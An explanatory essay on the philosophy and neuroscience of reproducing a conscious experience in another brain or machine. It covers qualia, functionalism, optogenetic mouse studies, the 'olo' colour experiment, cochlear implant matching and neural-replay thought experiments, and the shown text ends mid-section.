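# Reproducing an experience in another brain or machine: what would have to be copied

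## What does it mean to reproduce an experience?

To reproduce an experience is to create, in another brain or in a machine, an experience that feels the same as the original. Philosophers have argued about what this would take since at least 1689, when John Locke imagined a violet looking to one man the way a marigold looks to another. Consciousness researchers have since taken up the question, partly because the answer bears on whether computers could have experiences. Some hold that a copy needs only the right organisation of parts, whatever they are made of. Others hold that it needs living cells, or a body and surroundings like those of the original subject.

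This discussion uses one simple example throughout. A person sits in front of a lamp with a finger on a button, and presses it on seeing the lamp turn green. Light falls on the retina, activity spreads through the visual areas of the brain to the motor areas, and the finger moves. An observer with good enough instruments could record every step. The green also looks a certain way to the person, and a copy that reproduced every finger movement but not that look would not have reproduced the experience.

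Philosophers speak of the phenomenal character of an experience, which Farkas (2006), in *Indiscriminability and the Sameness of Appearance*, equates with what it is like to have the experience. The phrase "what it is like" goes back to Thomas Nagel. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, uses it to distinguish consciousness from intelligence. Intelligence concerns what a system does, such as pressing a button at the right moment, whereas consciousness concerns whether being that system feels like anything.

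Many authors use the word "qualia" for the properties that make up phenomenal character. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia* introduces them with vermilion, crimson and turquoise patches. Each patch gives a different experience, but the vermilion and crimson experiences share a property that the turquoise one lacks. So two experiences can match roughly or exactly. A copy of the green-light experience might match it only in being an experience of some shade of green, or it might match the exact shade. Most arguments about copying concern the exact match.

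### Type and token

If a page has the word "green" printed on it twice, it contains two tokens of one type. The same distinction applies to experiences. If a person sees a lamp turn green on Monday and again on Tuesday, and it looks exactly the same both times, they have had two tokens of one type of experience.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom applies the distinction to two brains in identical states, down to the atoms. Their experiences would be qualitatively identical, and so of one type, but whether there would be two experiences or only one is a separate question about tokens. Bostrom also sets personal identity aside, since one person might have two indistinguishable experiences at once, and two persons might conceivably share one. A copy could therefore have an experience of exactly the right type even if nobody had settled how many experiences there were, or whether the copy was the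 person who sat in front of the lamp.

### Sameness and indiscriminability

Asking a person whether two experiences differ is an unreliable test of whether they are the same type. Suppose A, B and C are green patches, each very slightly bluer than the one before. A person compares them in pairs and cannot tell A from B or B from C, but can tell A from C. If experiences that the person couldn't tell apart were always the same type, the experiences of A and C would have to be the same type too. Chuard and Corry, in *Looks Non-transitive!*, compare such cases to choosing between shades of beige in a hardware shop.

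Two patches can give experiences of different character even when a person cannot tell them apart. If such patches always gave the same character, A and B would give the same character, and so would B and C. Because sameness is transitive, A and C would then have to give the same character too. But the person can see that A and C differ, so at least one of the other two pairs must also differ in character.

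Farkas accounts for this by defining the two relations separately. Experiences have the same character if they have the same phenomenal properties. Discriminating between two things means judging, based on evidence, that they are distinct, and a person can lack evidence of a real difference.

Farkas reports an objection by Howard Robinson to the three-patch case. Patch B appears twice, once beside A and once beside C, and it may look different each time because a neighbouring colour can change how a patch looks. If so, all three of the person's judgements are correct, and the case doesn't bear on whether looking the same is transitive. Farkas avoids this problem by presenting thirty patches, running from blue to purple, one at a time. The person judges each to look the same as the one before, yet the thirtieth looks different from the first. Each patch appears only once, so there is only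 one way it looks, and at least one judgement must be mistaken. Farkas attributes the mistake to memory. Most people take a piece of the curtain along when they shop for matching upholstery, because they can remember that it was darkish green but not the exact shade.

Philosophers disagree about how to describe these cases. According to *The phenomenal sorites and response dependence*, they have generally assumed since Nelson Goodman's work of 1951 that looking the same is not transitive. Fara (2001), in *Phenomenal Continua and the Sorites*, rejected this because she thought it would force philosophers to give up the truism that if two things look the same and one looks red, the other looks red too. Chuard and Corry reply that three reddish patches can satisfy the truism, since all three can look red while the outer two look different shades of red. Deutsch (2005), in *Intentionalism and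 intransitivity*, argues that even having the same phenomenal character is not transitive. That would be a problem for any talk of types of experience, because a type needs definite members, so if A's experience belongs with B's, and B's with C's, then A's must belong with C's. Farkas's definition avoids this problem and still explains why people make the judgements they do, which is a good reason to prefer it here.

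Changes too small to notice could add up to an inaccurate copy of an experience. Suppose a surgeon altered a person's visual system in thirty tiny steps and asked after each one whether a green lamp still looked the same. The person could sincerely answer yes every time and end up with an experience quite unlike the original.

Comparing two people's experiences is harder still, because nobody has both. Some philosophers hold what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the Frege–Schlick view, that comparisons between different people's qualia make no sense. If they are right, nobody could succeed or fail at reproducing one person's experience in another person's brain. Otherwise, people with normal colour vision probably already differ in how they experience the same light. In a 1968 experiment described in the same entry, Hurvich and colleagues found the wavelength that looked purely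 green, neither bluish nor yellowish, to each of 50 people. The results ranged from 490 to 520 nanometres, and light 15 nanometres either side of pure green looks distinctly bluish or yellowish. A lamp at 505 nanometres would therefore look yellowish to a person at one end of the range and bluish to a person at the other, so showing two people the same lamp doesn't guarantee that they have the same experience.

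### Sufficient and necessary relations

Anyone who proposes a way to copy experiences claims that if a particular relation R(x, y) holds between the original system x and the copy y, then y has the same type of experience as x. E(x) denotes the type of experience that system x has.

- R is **sufficient** if no two systems that stand in R can differ in experience: whenever R(x, y) holds, E(x) = E(y).
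- R is **necessary** if sameness of experience requires it: whenever x and y have experiences and E(x) = E(y), R(x, y) holds.

To reproduce an experience, both systems must be conscious, but that is not sufficient, since one could be seeing green while the other tastes coffee. If experience depends only on the physical state of the brain and body, an exact physical copy is sufficient, because two people with no physical difference between them cannot differ in experience. If experience also depends on surroundings or on the past, the copy would have to match in those as well. But an exact physical copy is not necessary. When a person watches a lamp flash twice, their blood moves and countless molecules change places between the flashes, yet the second flash can look exactly like the first. If sameness of experience required an exact physical match, hardly anyone would ever have had the same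 type of experience twice.

The word "can" in these definitions could refer to logical or natural possibility, which Chalmers (1995) distinguishes in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*. A situation is logically possible if its description contains no contradiction, and naturally possible if it could occur under the actual laws of nature. Many philosophers think it is logically possible for a physical replica of a conscious person to have no experience, but agree that any replica in the actual world would be conscious. Natural possibility is the relevant kind for working out what a real copy would need. Being able to imagine a case is weak evidence even that it is logically possible. No one can discover by reflection alone that gold has the atomic number 79, yet on the usual view gold could not have had any other.

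Relations can also be ordered by strictness. If a stricter relation implies a looser one, and the looser one is sufficient, the stricter one is too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies this to behaviour, functional organisation and physical make-up. As philosophers usually understand these terms, a difference in behaviour implies a difference in functional organisation, which implies a physical difference. So if matching behaviour were enough to match experience, matching either functional organisation or physical state would also be enough. People mostly want to find the loosest sufficient relation, because anything stricter copies more than necessary.

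### The candidates, from loosest to strictest

**Same behaviour** means the same outputs for every possible history of inputs. Pressing a button when a lamp turns green is only a tiny part of that. Even a system that meets the full requirement could work differently inside. For example, an enormous lookup table could list the person's response to every possible history of inputs and respond by looking up the right entry.

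**Same computation** is harder to define. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, begin with external simulation, in which an observer interprets one system's states as standing for another's. A climate model simulates a storm in this sense because its users read some of its variables as pressures and temperatures. Implementing a computation is stricter, because it requires the system's physical states to correspond to the computation's states and to change as the computation would move between them. This must hold for every input over which the computation is defined, including those that never arrive, so matching a single recorded run is not enough. Kanai and Ma add a stronger relation, intrinsic realisation, in which the matching states are real causal divisions in the system rather than groupings that an observer has imposed.

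How much more "same computation" requires than "same behaviour" depends on whether the steps between input and output count. In earlier work, Kanai and Ma treated two internal states x and y as one functional state if every possible sequence of inputs w would lead to the same output from both: x ~ y if and only if b<sub>x</sub>(w) = b<sub>y</sub>(w) for all w, where b<sub>x</sub>(w) is the output when the system starts in state x and receives w. The lookup table and the brain are equivalent under that definition. Kanai and Ma now regard it as incomplete for consciousness and want to compare what happens inside the two systems when someone intervenes on their internal parts.

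**Same fine-grained functional organisation** is a standard that covers a system's internal workings. Chalmers specifies a functional organisation by listing its components and the possible states of each. He also specifies how each component's state depends on the inputs and on the earlier states of all the components, and how the outputs depend on the components' states. The components can be made of anything, so a silicon chip could in principle replace a neuron. Two systems with the same organisation are functional isomorphs if they are also in corresponding states at the time. Without that last condition, a sleeping twin would count as a copy of someone who is awake and looking at a lamp.

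Whether two systems share the same organisation depends on the grain, the level of detail at which they are compared. At a very coarse grain, a brain has two components, its left and right hemispheres, and many other things share that organisation. Chalmers requires a grain fine enough to determine all of the system's dispositions to behave, and he thinks the level of neurons is probably fine enough.

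**Same physical state** requires the material to match as well.

| Relation | What has to match | What may still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Same behaviour | Outputs, for every possible history of inputs | Everything inside the system |
| Same computation | The transitions between computational states, for every input | The parts that carry out the transitions, and how many there are |
| Same fine-grained functional organisation | The parts, their possible states, and how these depend on one another | The material of the parts |
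| Same physical state | The material too, down to the atoms | Location, surroundings and past |

Some proposals do not fit this order. For example, someone could force a brain's neurons to repeat their activity from when the lamp turned green, while changing how they would have responded to a red lamp. The activity would then match, but the functional organisation would not.

### Two meanings of "same information"

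People often say that a copy would need the same information as the original. They may mean either of two things.

They may mean that both systems carry the same information about the world. Claude Shannon's theory measures this by how much knowing the state of one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If the lamp is green on a random half of the trials, a detector that is always right carries one bit of information about it on each trial. A photocell behind a green filter carries that bit, and so does the finger on the button. Seth points out that such measures apply to almost anything, whether or not it processes information. It would be very odd to conclude that the photocell has the person's experience of green.

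They may instead mean that the two systems have the same internal pattern of differences. The person's state on seeing green differs slightly from their state on seeing turquoise, and much more from their state on seeing red. The photocell has only two states and therefore one difference, so in this sense it has almost none of the person's information.

A system can also keep the same pattern of internal states while those states come to carry information about different things. Suppose an engineer crossed the connections from a camera to an artificial visual system, so that red light produced the state that green light used to produce. The system's internal states would differ from one another just as before, but the state that once indicated green would indicate red. It is disputed whether the character of an experience depends on the internal pattern or on the light outside.

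### The main positions

The substrate of a system is the physical material and mechanism in which its organisation exists, such as neurons and their chemistry in a brain, or silicon circuits in a computer. Substrate independence is the thesis that the right organisation gives rise to the same experience in any substrate. Seth thinks no one should expect this to hold for every material, because some may be unsuitable. He prefers the term substrate flexibility, which allows some materials other than carbon-based tissue, but not necessarily all.

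Functionalism is, roughly, the view that consciousness depends on what a system does and not on its material. Computational functionalism is the more specific view that carrying out the right computation is enough for consciousness. Seth uses "computation" in Alan Turing's sense, to mean manipulating symbols by a finite set of rules, as ordinary digital computers do. If computational functionalism is true, consciousness has some substrate flexibility, since more than one material can carry out the same computation. But a person could accept substrate flexibility without accepting computational functionalism. They could believe that something other than a brain might have the right organisation, but that this organisation involves continuous electrical fields or exact timing, which a Turing computation can only approximate.

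Biological naturalism is the view that consciousness depends on properties of living systems that computation alone does not reproduce. Seth defends a version in which only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. John Searle, who introduced the term, used it for the claim that conscious states are higher-level, irreducible properties of lower-level neurobiological states. In *Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room*, Loginov, Vasilyev and colleagues (2026) distinguish biological naturalists from computational functionalists by substrate independence, which functionalists assume and naturalists deny. They place Seth in between because he is flexible about the substrate. Seth allows that life need not be carbon-based, so the labels overlap.

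According to a keynote abstract for ESPP (2026), a meeting of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, the philosopher Ned Block traces the disagreement to the difference between role and realiser. A role is a causal job. In the lamp example, some state of the person has the job of responding to green light and leading to the button press, and perhaps to a memory and a remark about the colour. The realiser is the physical mechanism that does that job in this person. Computational functionalists say the role determines the experience, while biological naturalists say the realiser does. The keynote speaker objects that the two are inextricable in living, conscious beings. If so, copying a brain's organisation at a fine grain may be impossible in practice without also copying much of its material.

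### Absent and inverted experience

A copy could fail in two ways. The literature speaks of absent qualia and inverted qualia.

In a case of **absent experience**, the copy stands in the proposed relation to the original but has no experience. It still presses the button when the lamp turns green and reports that it saw green. Block's best-known example, which Chalmers discusses, is the population of China arranged to have the functional organisation of a single brain. Block finds it bizarre that a group mind would result. Chalmers answers that it seems just as strange that a hundred billion neurons should give rise to consciousness, and they do. Intuition does not settle much here.

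In a case of **inverted experience**, the copy has an experience, but one of a different character. The green lamp might give it the experience that the original person has on seeing red. Locke described a similar case, in which two men's organs differ so that a violet produces in one man's mind the idea that a marigold produces in the other's, and vice versa. Both men have always called violets blue and marigolds yellow, and both can sort the flowers correctly. Locke concluded that nobody could ever discover the difference, because one man's mind cannot pass into another man's body to see how things appear there.

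An inverted spectrum would probably be detectable in ordinary human colour vision. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, yellows reach their greatest saturation at a higher level of lightness than blues do. If a person's experiences of yellow and blue were exchanged but her colour vision were otherwise normal, she would judge the most vivid colours she calls blue to be lighter than the most vivid ones she calls yellow, and an experimenter could detect the difference. There are also more distinguishable steps of hue between blue and red than between yellow and green, so she would confuse some colours that other people can tell apart. Defenders of the inverted spectrum, including Block, reply that other creatures could have colour experience without these asymmetries, and that an inversion among them would be enough to make the point.

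Even an undetectable inversion like this would show only that matching behaviour does not guarantee matching experience. A functionalist can accept that, because two systems that behave alike may be organised differently inside. A counterexample to functionalism would be a pair of functional isomorphs, systems with the same functional organisation, that had different experiences. If one of them had no experience, the shared organisation would not be sufficient for consciousness. If their experiences were merely inverted, the organisation might still guarantee some experience, but something else, perhaps the neurophysiology, would determine whether it was of green or red. Chalmers argues, from imagined cases in which silicon chips gradually replace neurons, that neither difference is naturally possible between functional isomorphs.

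## How much of a brain has to be stimulated to bring a perception back?

Stimulating the right neurons can make a person see a light that isn't there. Surgeons have electrically stimulated the primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes, in patients undergoing neurosurgery. Patients have reported spots of light, patterns, shapes, motion and colours, according to *Cortical layer–specific critical dynamics triggering perception* (Marshel, Kim and colleagues, 2019). Engineers hope to use the same effect in visual prostheses to restore some sight to blind people. But an electrode activates many kinds of neurons around it, so the patients' reports don't reveal which neurons produce a given percept, or how few would be enough. Experiments on mice give a more exact answer because researchers can now choose which individual cells to stimulate.

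### Recreating a learned pattern in mice

These experiments use optogenetics. Researchers give neurons a gene for a light-sensitive protein, so that a laser pointed at a neuron makes it fire. A hologram splits the laser into many beams and aims each one at a different neuron. A second protein glows when a neuron is active, so a microscope can record the responses of hundreds of other cells.

Marshel and colleagues trained seven mice to lick a spout when a screen showed moving stripes of one orientation, and to hold back when the stripes were at right angles to it. The mice got water for a correct lick and a puff of air for a wrong one. The researchers picked about 40 neurons that responded mainly to the first orientation and about 40 that responded mainly to the second. Then they removed the stripes and stimulated one of the two groups with the laser.

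One mouse responded correctly in the first session. The other six needed several sessions in which the laser accompanied faint stripes before they could tell the two groups of neurons apart with no stripes on the screen. Over the following weeks, five of the mice were right on about 89% of laser trials and 91% of trials with real stripes.

Marshel and colleagues tested whether the mice had only learned that one odd sensation meant water and another meant a puff of air. They stimulated new neurons that had the same preferences but lay at a different depth in the cortex. Three mice told the new groups apart without further training, and so did a fourth mouse that never received the new stimulation together with stripes. Three of the seven mice eventually learned to tell one random group of neurons from another, but this learning didn't carry over to new random groups. So stimulating the new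 orientation-selective neurons must have had an effect in common with stimulating the old ones, and the most natural candidate is the effect that stripes of that orientation normally have.

Recordings from other neurons support this. In four mice that had never learned the task, the researchers trained a statistical classifier to tell which stripes a mouse was seeing, using only neurons that the laser never touched. When they stimulated the orientation-selective neurons, the classifier could usually identify the matching orientation. When they stimulated random neurons, it did no better than with no stimulation. *Probing inter-areal computations with a two-photon holographic mesoscope* later extended the test to four orientations, and a decoder trained only on responses to real stripes could again classify activity produced by the laser alone.

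In *Controlling Visually Guided Behavior by Holographic Recalling of Cortical Ensembles* (2019), Carrillo-Reid, Han and colleagues used a similar licking task but stimulated far fewer cells. In trained mice, the stripes that meant "lick" reliably activated a group of about 14 neurons within the small area under the microscope. Some of these were pattern completion neurons, which can activate the rest of the group when they fire. When the stripes were faint, stimulating such neurons improved the mice's performance. With no stripes on the screen, stimulating just two of them could make a mouse lick if the rest of the group also became active.

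The same researchers also tried to disrupt the group by stimulating 6 to 13 unrelated neurons while the "lick" stripes were on the screen. The stripes then activated the usual group about 4% of the time, down from 88%, but the mice's performance score fell only from about 82% to 67%. The paper describes such groups as apparently necessary and sufficient for the behaviour. The evidence for "necessary" looks weak because the mice still did fairly well without the group. Other neurons, perhaps outside the imaged area, were probably enough for the mice to tell the stripes apart.

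### How few neurons are enough

Marshel and colleagues also stimulated smaller and smaller subsets of the orientation-selective neurons. The mice performed close to their best with about 20. The two most sensitive mice could distinguish stimulation of two neurons from stimulation of two others, if the neurons were in layer 5, a deep layer of the cortex that sends signals to other parts of the brain. That result rests on only 24 trials in one mouse and 23 in the other, and it just passed the usual test of statistical significance. No mouse succeeded with single neurons.

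Dalgleish, Russell and colleagues (2020), in *How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?*, gave six mice a simpler task. The mice had to lick when they detected any stimulation of the part of the cortex that receives touch signals from the whiskers. They began to notice it when about 14 neurons were active, and performance levelled off at about 37. In another set of tests, mice improved with practice, detecting small groups of neurons on 17% of trials in one session and 28% in the next. They improved about equally whether the researchers stimulated the same neurons or different ones.

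The number is similarly small for smell. A mouse has about 1,000 types of smell receptor, and *Illuminating odors* describes an experiment by Smear and colleagues in which mice detected the activation of cells with just one of these types.

Such small numbers are possible because the rest of the brain responds. In Marshel and colleagues' experiments, stimulating some neurons that preferred one orientation also activated many others with the same preference. In the researchers' mathematical model of a group of N such neurons, stimulating on the order of √N of them is enough to activate a number proportional to N, so a group four times as large would need only about twice as many neurons stimulated. Karl Deisseroth, the study's senior author, asked why people aren't hallucinating all the time if 20 or so neurons can produce a perception, according to GEN's *Literal window into the brain shows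 how to induce illusions in mice*. One answer, based on the model, is that the connections have to be strong enough to amplify a small input but weak enough that random firing doesn't set off the whole group.

Stimulating neurons doesn't always amplify activity nearby. Dalgleish and colleagues found that activating more neurons made more of the surrounding neurons less active. They chose neurons without regard to what those neurons normally respond to, which may explain the difference. The number of neurons may also matter. In visual cortex, *Feature-specific inhibitory connectivity augments the accuracy of cortical representations* reports opposite effects on the surrounding network depending on the size of the stimulated group. The mice in Dalgleish and colleagues' experiment still licked, so the signal must have reached other parts of the brain.

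An experimenter therefore has to stimulate 20 neurons in an otherwise intact brain, and many more become active as a result. This doesn't show that 20 neurons in a dish could see stripes. Copying an experience this way would require the 20 neurons plus the rest of a brain, or something that responded as the rest of a brain does. Whether forcing every neuron in a brain to repeat its earlier activity would be enough is a separate question.

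### What an animal's behaviour shows about its experience

A mouse can't describe what the stimulation was like, and its behaviour in a two-choice task shows only that the laser's effect was more like one alternative than the other. Similarly, a person told to press a button for a green lamp and do nothing for a red one would press it for emerald, for lime, and perhaps for a strange, slightly greenish flicker, and nobody could tell from the button press which of these they saw.

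Marshel and colleagues claim only that stimulating each group of neurons triggered a percept closer to the matching stripes than to the other stripes. They also found that the laser produced a larger response in the surrounding neurons than the real stripes did. GEN quotes a comment that the researchers were "either recreating the natural perception or creating something a whole lot like it", and whether they copied the experience depends on which of these they did.

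The stimulation may also have produced an urge to lick without any visual percept. Carrillo-Reid and colleagues found activity resembling the "lick" group's usual response when mice licked by mistake at the wrong stripes. The mice may have misperceived the stripes, or the group may have become involved in the decision to lick. Marshel and colleagues have better evidence on this point. In sessions where a mouse mostly licked wrongly, the overall pattern of activity in its visual cortex still followed the stripes, as it did when the mouse was responding well.

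In the whisker experiments, a mouse that detects stimulation of its touch cortex may not feel a touch, and might instead notice something unfamiliar. *A latent pool of neurons silenced by sensory-evoked inhibition can be recruited* comes closer to testing for touch. Researchers trained 12 mice to report which side's whiskers had moved, then shone light over the touch cortex on one side. At the most effective brightness, the mice reported a touch on the opposite side of the body 23 percentage points more often than one on the same side, compared with 2 points without light. Which way they licked depended on the rule they had learned, so the light wasn't simply causing a movement in a fixed direction. Still, the light misled them only some of the time, even though it activated many neurons at once.

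Experiments that measure degrees of similarity can show more than those that only record a choice between two answers. Chong and colleagues (2020) gave mice synthetic odours by using light to activate chosen clusters of cells in the smell system. As the review *Olfactory Optogenetics* describes, they then changed which clusters were active, or when each became active relative to the others. Both kinds of change altered the mice's recognition, by varying amounts. So reproducing an odour exactly depends on when the cells fire as well as which cells fire.

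In *Perceptography unveils the causal contribution of inferior temporal cortex to visual perception*, researchers stimulated about one cubic millimetre of a high-level visual area in macaque monkeys. They combined behavioural tests with machine learning to produce pictures of how the stimulation changed the monkeys' perception. These pictures give much more detail than a lick, although they still rely on inferring an animal's experience from its choices.

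### Olo, a colour outside the normal range

Experiments on human colour vision avoid some of these problems because people can describe what they see and adjust another light until it matches. The retina has three types of cone cell, L, M and S, which respond best to long, medium and short wavelengths. Their ranges overlap, so any light that activates M cones also activates nearby L cones, S cones or both. Fong, Doyle and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *Novel color via stimulation of individual photoreceptors at population scale* by aiming a laser at one cone after another.

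The researchers first mapped the types of 1,000 to 2,000 cones in a small patch of each person's retina. During the experiment, they tracked the eye's movements with infrared light and delivered about 100,000 tiny doses of laser light a second, aiming only at the M cones. The person saw a small coloured square slightly to one side of where they were looking.

Five people took part and made 222 colour matches with this and other patterns of stimulation. They described the M-cone colour, which the researchers named olo, as blue-green and more saturated than any they had seen. They always gave it 4 out of 4 for saturation, whereas the closest light of a single wavelength averaged 2.9. Single-wavelength lights give the most saturated colours of ordinary vision, and all five had to dilute olo with white light before it matched one. When the researchers shifted each dose of light to a cone two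 places away, the colour changed to that of the laser. Fong and colleagues estimate that even when the aim was at its best, only a third of the light the cones absorbed reached the intended ones, so nobody has yet seen what activating M cones alone would look like.

The experiment also showed that a laser that ordinarily looks green could look orange, yellow, green or blue-green, depending on which cones it reached. Conversely, screens mix red, green and blue light to activate the cones as a quite different light would, so the two look the same. These facts suggest that a person could see the green of the lamp again without a green lamp, if the same pattern of cone activity reached the same visual system in the same state.

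The pattern has to include enough cones and change over time. A single M cone can respond the same way to a bright light of one wavelength and a dimmer light of another, so it can't distinguish them. *Spatial summation of individual cones in human color vision* explains that the brain compares the responses of different types of cone and infers which light was most likely. *It's not easy seeing green* describes how the colours people report vary greatly when researchers flash a cone-sized spot on a dark background. When Fong and colleagues held every cone's activity constant, the colour faded in less than ten seconds. To keep it visible, they had to switch cones on and off about 1,000 times a second, as the eye's small movements normally do.

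Since olo begins in the eye, the rest of the visual system processes the signals normally. The experiment therefore provides a lot of evidence about which inputs make a person see a colour, but little about how much of the brain behind the eye a copy could leave out.

### Matching the sound of a cochlear implant

Cochlear implants let us compare a natural experience with a coarse artificial substitute. An implant divides sound into frequency bands and stimulates the auditory nerve through electrodes in the inner ear. Current devices have only 12 to 24 electrodes (Kopsch, Plontke and Rahne, 2025, *Acoustic simulation of cochlear implant sound to approximate the perceptual experience*). People with an implant in one ear and normal hearing in the other can compare the two themselves, which avoids the problem of comparing two people's experiences when nobody has both.

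*Ten years of research on the sound quality of cochlear implants* (Dorman, Natale and Stohl, 2026) reviews a long series of such comparisons. The researchers play clear speech directly to the implant and an altered version to the hearing ear. The patient says how the two differ, and a moderator adjusts the altered version until the two sound as alike as possible. One patient said her implant sounded like someone talking from behind a door, and her best match kept only a narrow band of frequencies. About a third of patients with one hearing ear could get a close match.

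*Close approximations to the sound of a cochlear implant* (Dorman, Natale and colleagues, 2024) describes ten of the best matches, which patients rated 9.5 to 10 out of 10 for similarity. The patients all had electrode arrays of the same length and the same manufacturer's signal processing, yet the matches fell into two quite different groups. Some had a narrow range of frequencies with the differences between them blurred, while others had a wide range and no blurring. Apparently the same kind of device can give different people different experiences of the same speech. *A digital audio workstation approach for matching the sound quality of speech* (Dennison, Berg and colleagues, 2026) has since extended the method to music with 11 adults. Even a rating of 10 means only that the patient couldn't find a difference, and people can miss small differences between experiences.

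The comparisons also show that two signals can let a person recognise the same words and still sound very different. Researchers have long simulated implants with vocoders, which divide speech into a few frequency bands and rebuild it from noise or pure tones. People with normal hearing understand vocoded speech about as well as implant users understand ordinary speech, according to *The sound sensation of a pure tone in cochlear implant recipients*. But when Dorman and colleagues asked eight patients to compare the two, seven found that vocoded speech sounded unlike the implant.

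The same stimulation may also produce a different experience after years of use. Dorman and colleagues describe a survey of 255 implant users in which about 20% chose "clear" for how speech had sounded soon after doctors switched on the implant, and 66% chose it for how speech sounded several years later. Words such as "metallic" and "Mickey Mouse-like" became less common. Users of shorter electrode arrays described the early sound as high-pitched more often, but this difference between devices disappeared over time. Dorman and colleagues suggest that the cortex comes to override differences in what the electrodes deliver. But the users described the early sound from memory, and they may have grown used to a sound that hadn't changed. Repeating the matching test with the same patients over several years would help decide between these explanations.

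## Would replaying the same neural activity be enough?

When researchers stimulate 20 neurons in a mouse, the rest of its brain is free to respond. Suppose they could instead control every neuron in a person's brain. They record each neuron's activity while she watches the lamp turn green. Later, with the lamp off, they make each neuron repeat exactly what it did. If her experience depends only on which neurons fire and when, this replay should make her see green again.

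But if a machine replays the activity by firing each neuron on cue, the neurons no longer have to be connected or affect one another. They don't even have to be in the same building. Philosophers and neuroscientists have used this to argue that matching the activity can't be enough to reproduce the experience.

### Zuboff's scattered brain

In Zuboff's *The Story of a Brain*, a work of philosophical fiction from 1981, a young man's whole body is rotting except for his nervous system. His scientist friends put his brain in a bath of nutrients and attach a machine that can produce any pattern of firing in it. They believe a person's experience depends on the pattern of activity in his nervous system, so they give him the pattern of someone looking down through a hole in a frozen pond and assume he enjoys the view.

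One night a drunken watchman falls against the bath and splits the brain in two. The scientists consider connecting the halves by wire or radio, but either way the impulses would arrive slightly late and garble the pattern. So they fit each half with a cartridge that plays, at the right moments, the impulses that would have come from the other half. Each half now behaves just as it would in a whole brain, although neither affects the other.

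A worried colleague called Cassander keeps pointing out that the others are dropping conditions that normally hold when someone has an experience, and they have an answer each time.

| What the scientists do or propose | Condition they drop | Why they think it doesn't matter |
|---|---|---|
| Join the separated halves by wire or radio | Proximity | Impulses still cross from one half to the other |
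| Programme the incoming impulses in advance | Causal connection | Each half still receives the same impulses at the same times |
| Run the two halves on different days | Synchrony | Nothing in one half registers when the other half runs |
| Stop keeping the halves facing each other | Spatial arrangement | Nothing in a neuron registers where the others are |
| Swap a worn neuron for another of its type | Identity of the neurons | The body constantly replaces a neuron's matter anyway |

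Over ten centuries, people keep dividing the brain until each neuron has its own bath, cartridge and attendant. By then the attendants have gone back to firing the neurons in the original order, though nobody has given a reason to. An attendant called Spoilar sees his neighbour's bath break. His own neuron is the same type, so he offers to fire it once in place of the neighbour's and again later for himself. Then he realises that one neuron of each type could do all the firing for the brain. And if no neuron registers how often it has fired, or in what order, each needs to fire only once.

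One neuron of each type firing once would therefore produce every experience anyone could have. Neurons of every type are already firing in the attendants' own heads, so the project is pointless. Zuboff adds that the conclusion undermines itself. The scientists believed that experience depends on neural activity because of what they had observed about brains. But if a few stray firings are enough for every possible experience, including the experience of studying a brain, the scientists have no reason to trust those observations.

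So at least one of Cassander's conditions must matter if the scientists were right to think that experience depends on the brain at all, but the story doesn't establish which one. Throughout, the scientists make the poor assumption that a change can't affect the experience unless it registers in some neuron. An experience presumably depends on many neurons together, and a fact about how they are related needn't register in any single one. The scientists also say that a mouth attached to the brain would report the usual experience, but it would do so only because the cartridges made it.

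Causal connection seems to be the most important condition. In a normal brain, if neuron A hadn't fired, neuron B might not have fired. Once the cartridges are in place, B fires whatever A does. Maudlin (1989) concludes in *Computation and Consciousness* that the separated neurons no longer carry out the brain's computation, so a computational functionalist can reject the story at that step. He also thinks the story could support a computational approach, since it shows that a bare pattern of firing leaves out something important.

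### Replaying the green light

Gidon, Aru and Larkum, in *Does brain activity cause consciousness?* (2022), retold Zuboff's story using techniques that neuroscientists already use on small numbers of cells. The main one is the voltage clamp. An electrode measures the voltage across a neuron's membrane, and an amplifier injects the current needed to bring that voltage to the value the experimenter wants. In squid, researchers have recorded an impulse at the end of one neuron and then replayed it there, and the next neuron responded almost exactly as it had to the original.

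In the thought experiment, a participant sees a green light and presses a button while researchers record every impulse in her brain. They then manipulate her brain in three steps, and after each step they ask whether she still sees green.

In step 1, they replay the impulses into the same neurons with no light present. She presses the button again, because they also control the neurons that move her finger. Her brain is intact and its firing is the same as before, but the clamp now causes each impulse and overrides any influence of one neuron on another. Anyone who thinks she no longer sees green has to accept that firing alone isn't enough.

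In step 2, they block all the synapses, the junctions through which neurons influence one another. The firing stays the same because the clamp was already controlling it. If she saw green in step 1 but doesn't now, the synapses must contribute something to the experience other than their effect on firing.

In step 3, surgeons cut out her visual cortex, keep it alive, and move it away from the rest of the brain, while the replay continues in both parts. Someone who thinks the move makes a difference but the cut doesn't has to explain why distance matters. If they think neither makes a difference, they have no obvious reason to object to further cuts, even if her neurons end up scattered across the world.

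Gidon and colleagues find that many theories of consciousness don't clearly identify a step at which the experience would be lost. According to global workspace theory, for example, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, and a replay reproduces the pattern of the broadcast. If consciousness is the brain's electromagnetic field, as some theories hold, the experience could be lost at step 3, because moving the tissue changes the field. It could be lost at step 1 under theories that require neurons to affect one another, including integrated information theory (IIT). The researchers ask whether the only reason to add such a requirement to a theory would be to avoid concluding that a scattered brain is conscious.

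They also compare the brain with the heart. If researchers replayed the activity of every muscle cell in a heart, it would pump blood even though the cells no longer triggered one another. It would be surprising if the same method worked for the heart but failed for the brain. But a heart whose cells were scattered across the world wouldn't pump anything, so the comparison supports, at most, the claim that the person would see green in step 1.

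It's hard to see how the replay could show whether consciousness depends on neural activity or on cause and effect, though Gidon and colleagues describe it as a decisive test. The participant presses the button at every step because the researchers make her. If they clamped only her visual cortex and left the rest of her brain free, the visual cortex would send out the same signals as before, and she would give the same report whether or not the clamp had changed what she saw. Similarly, if consciousness requires neurons to affect one another, a visual prosthesis that stimulates too large an area should reduce the patient's experience, but the patient might not be able to report the loss.

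### A clamp that injects no current

So far, a functionalist can say that the replay fails because the clamp replaces the normal causes of firing. *Does neural computation feel like something?* (Gidon, Aru and Larkum, 2025) describes a computer simulation of a very small visual system in which the clamp leaves those causes in place.

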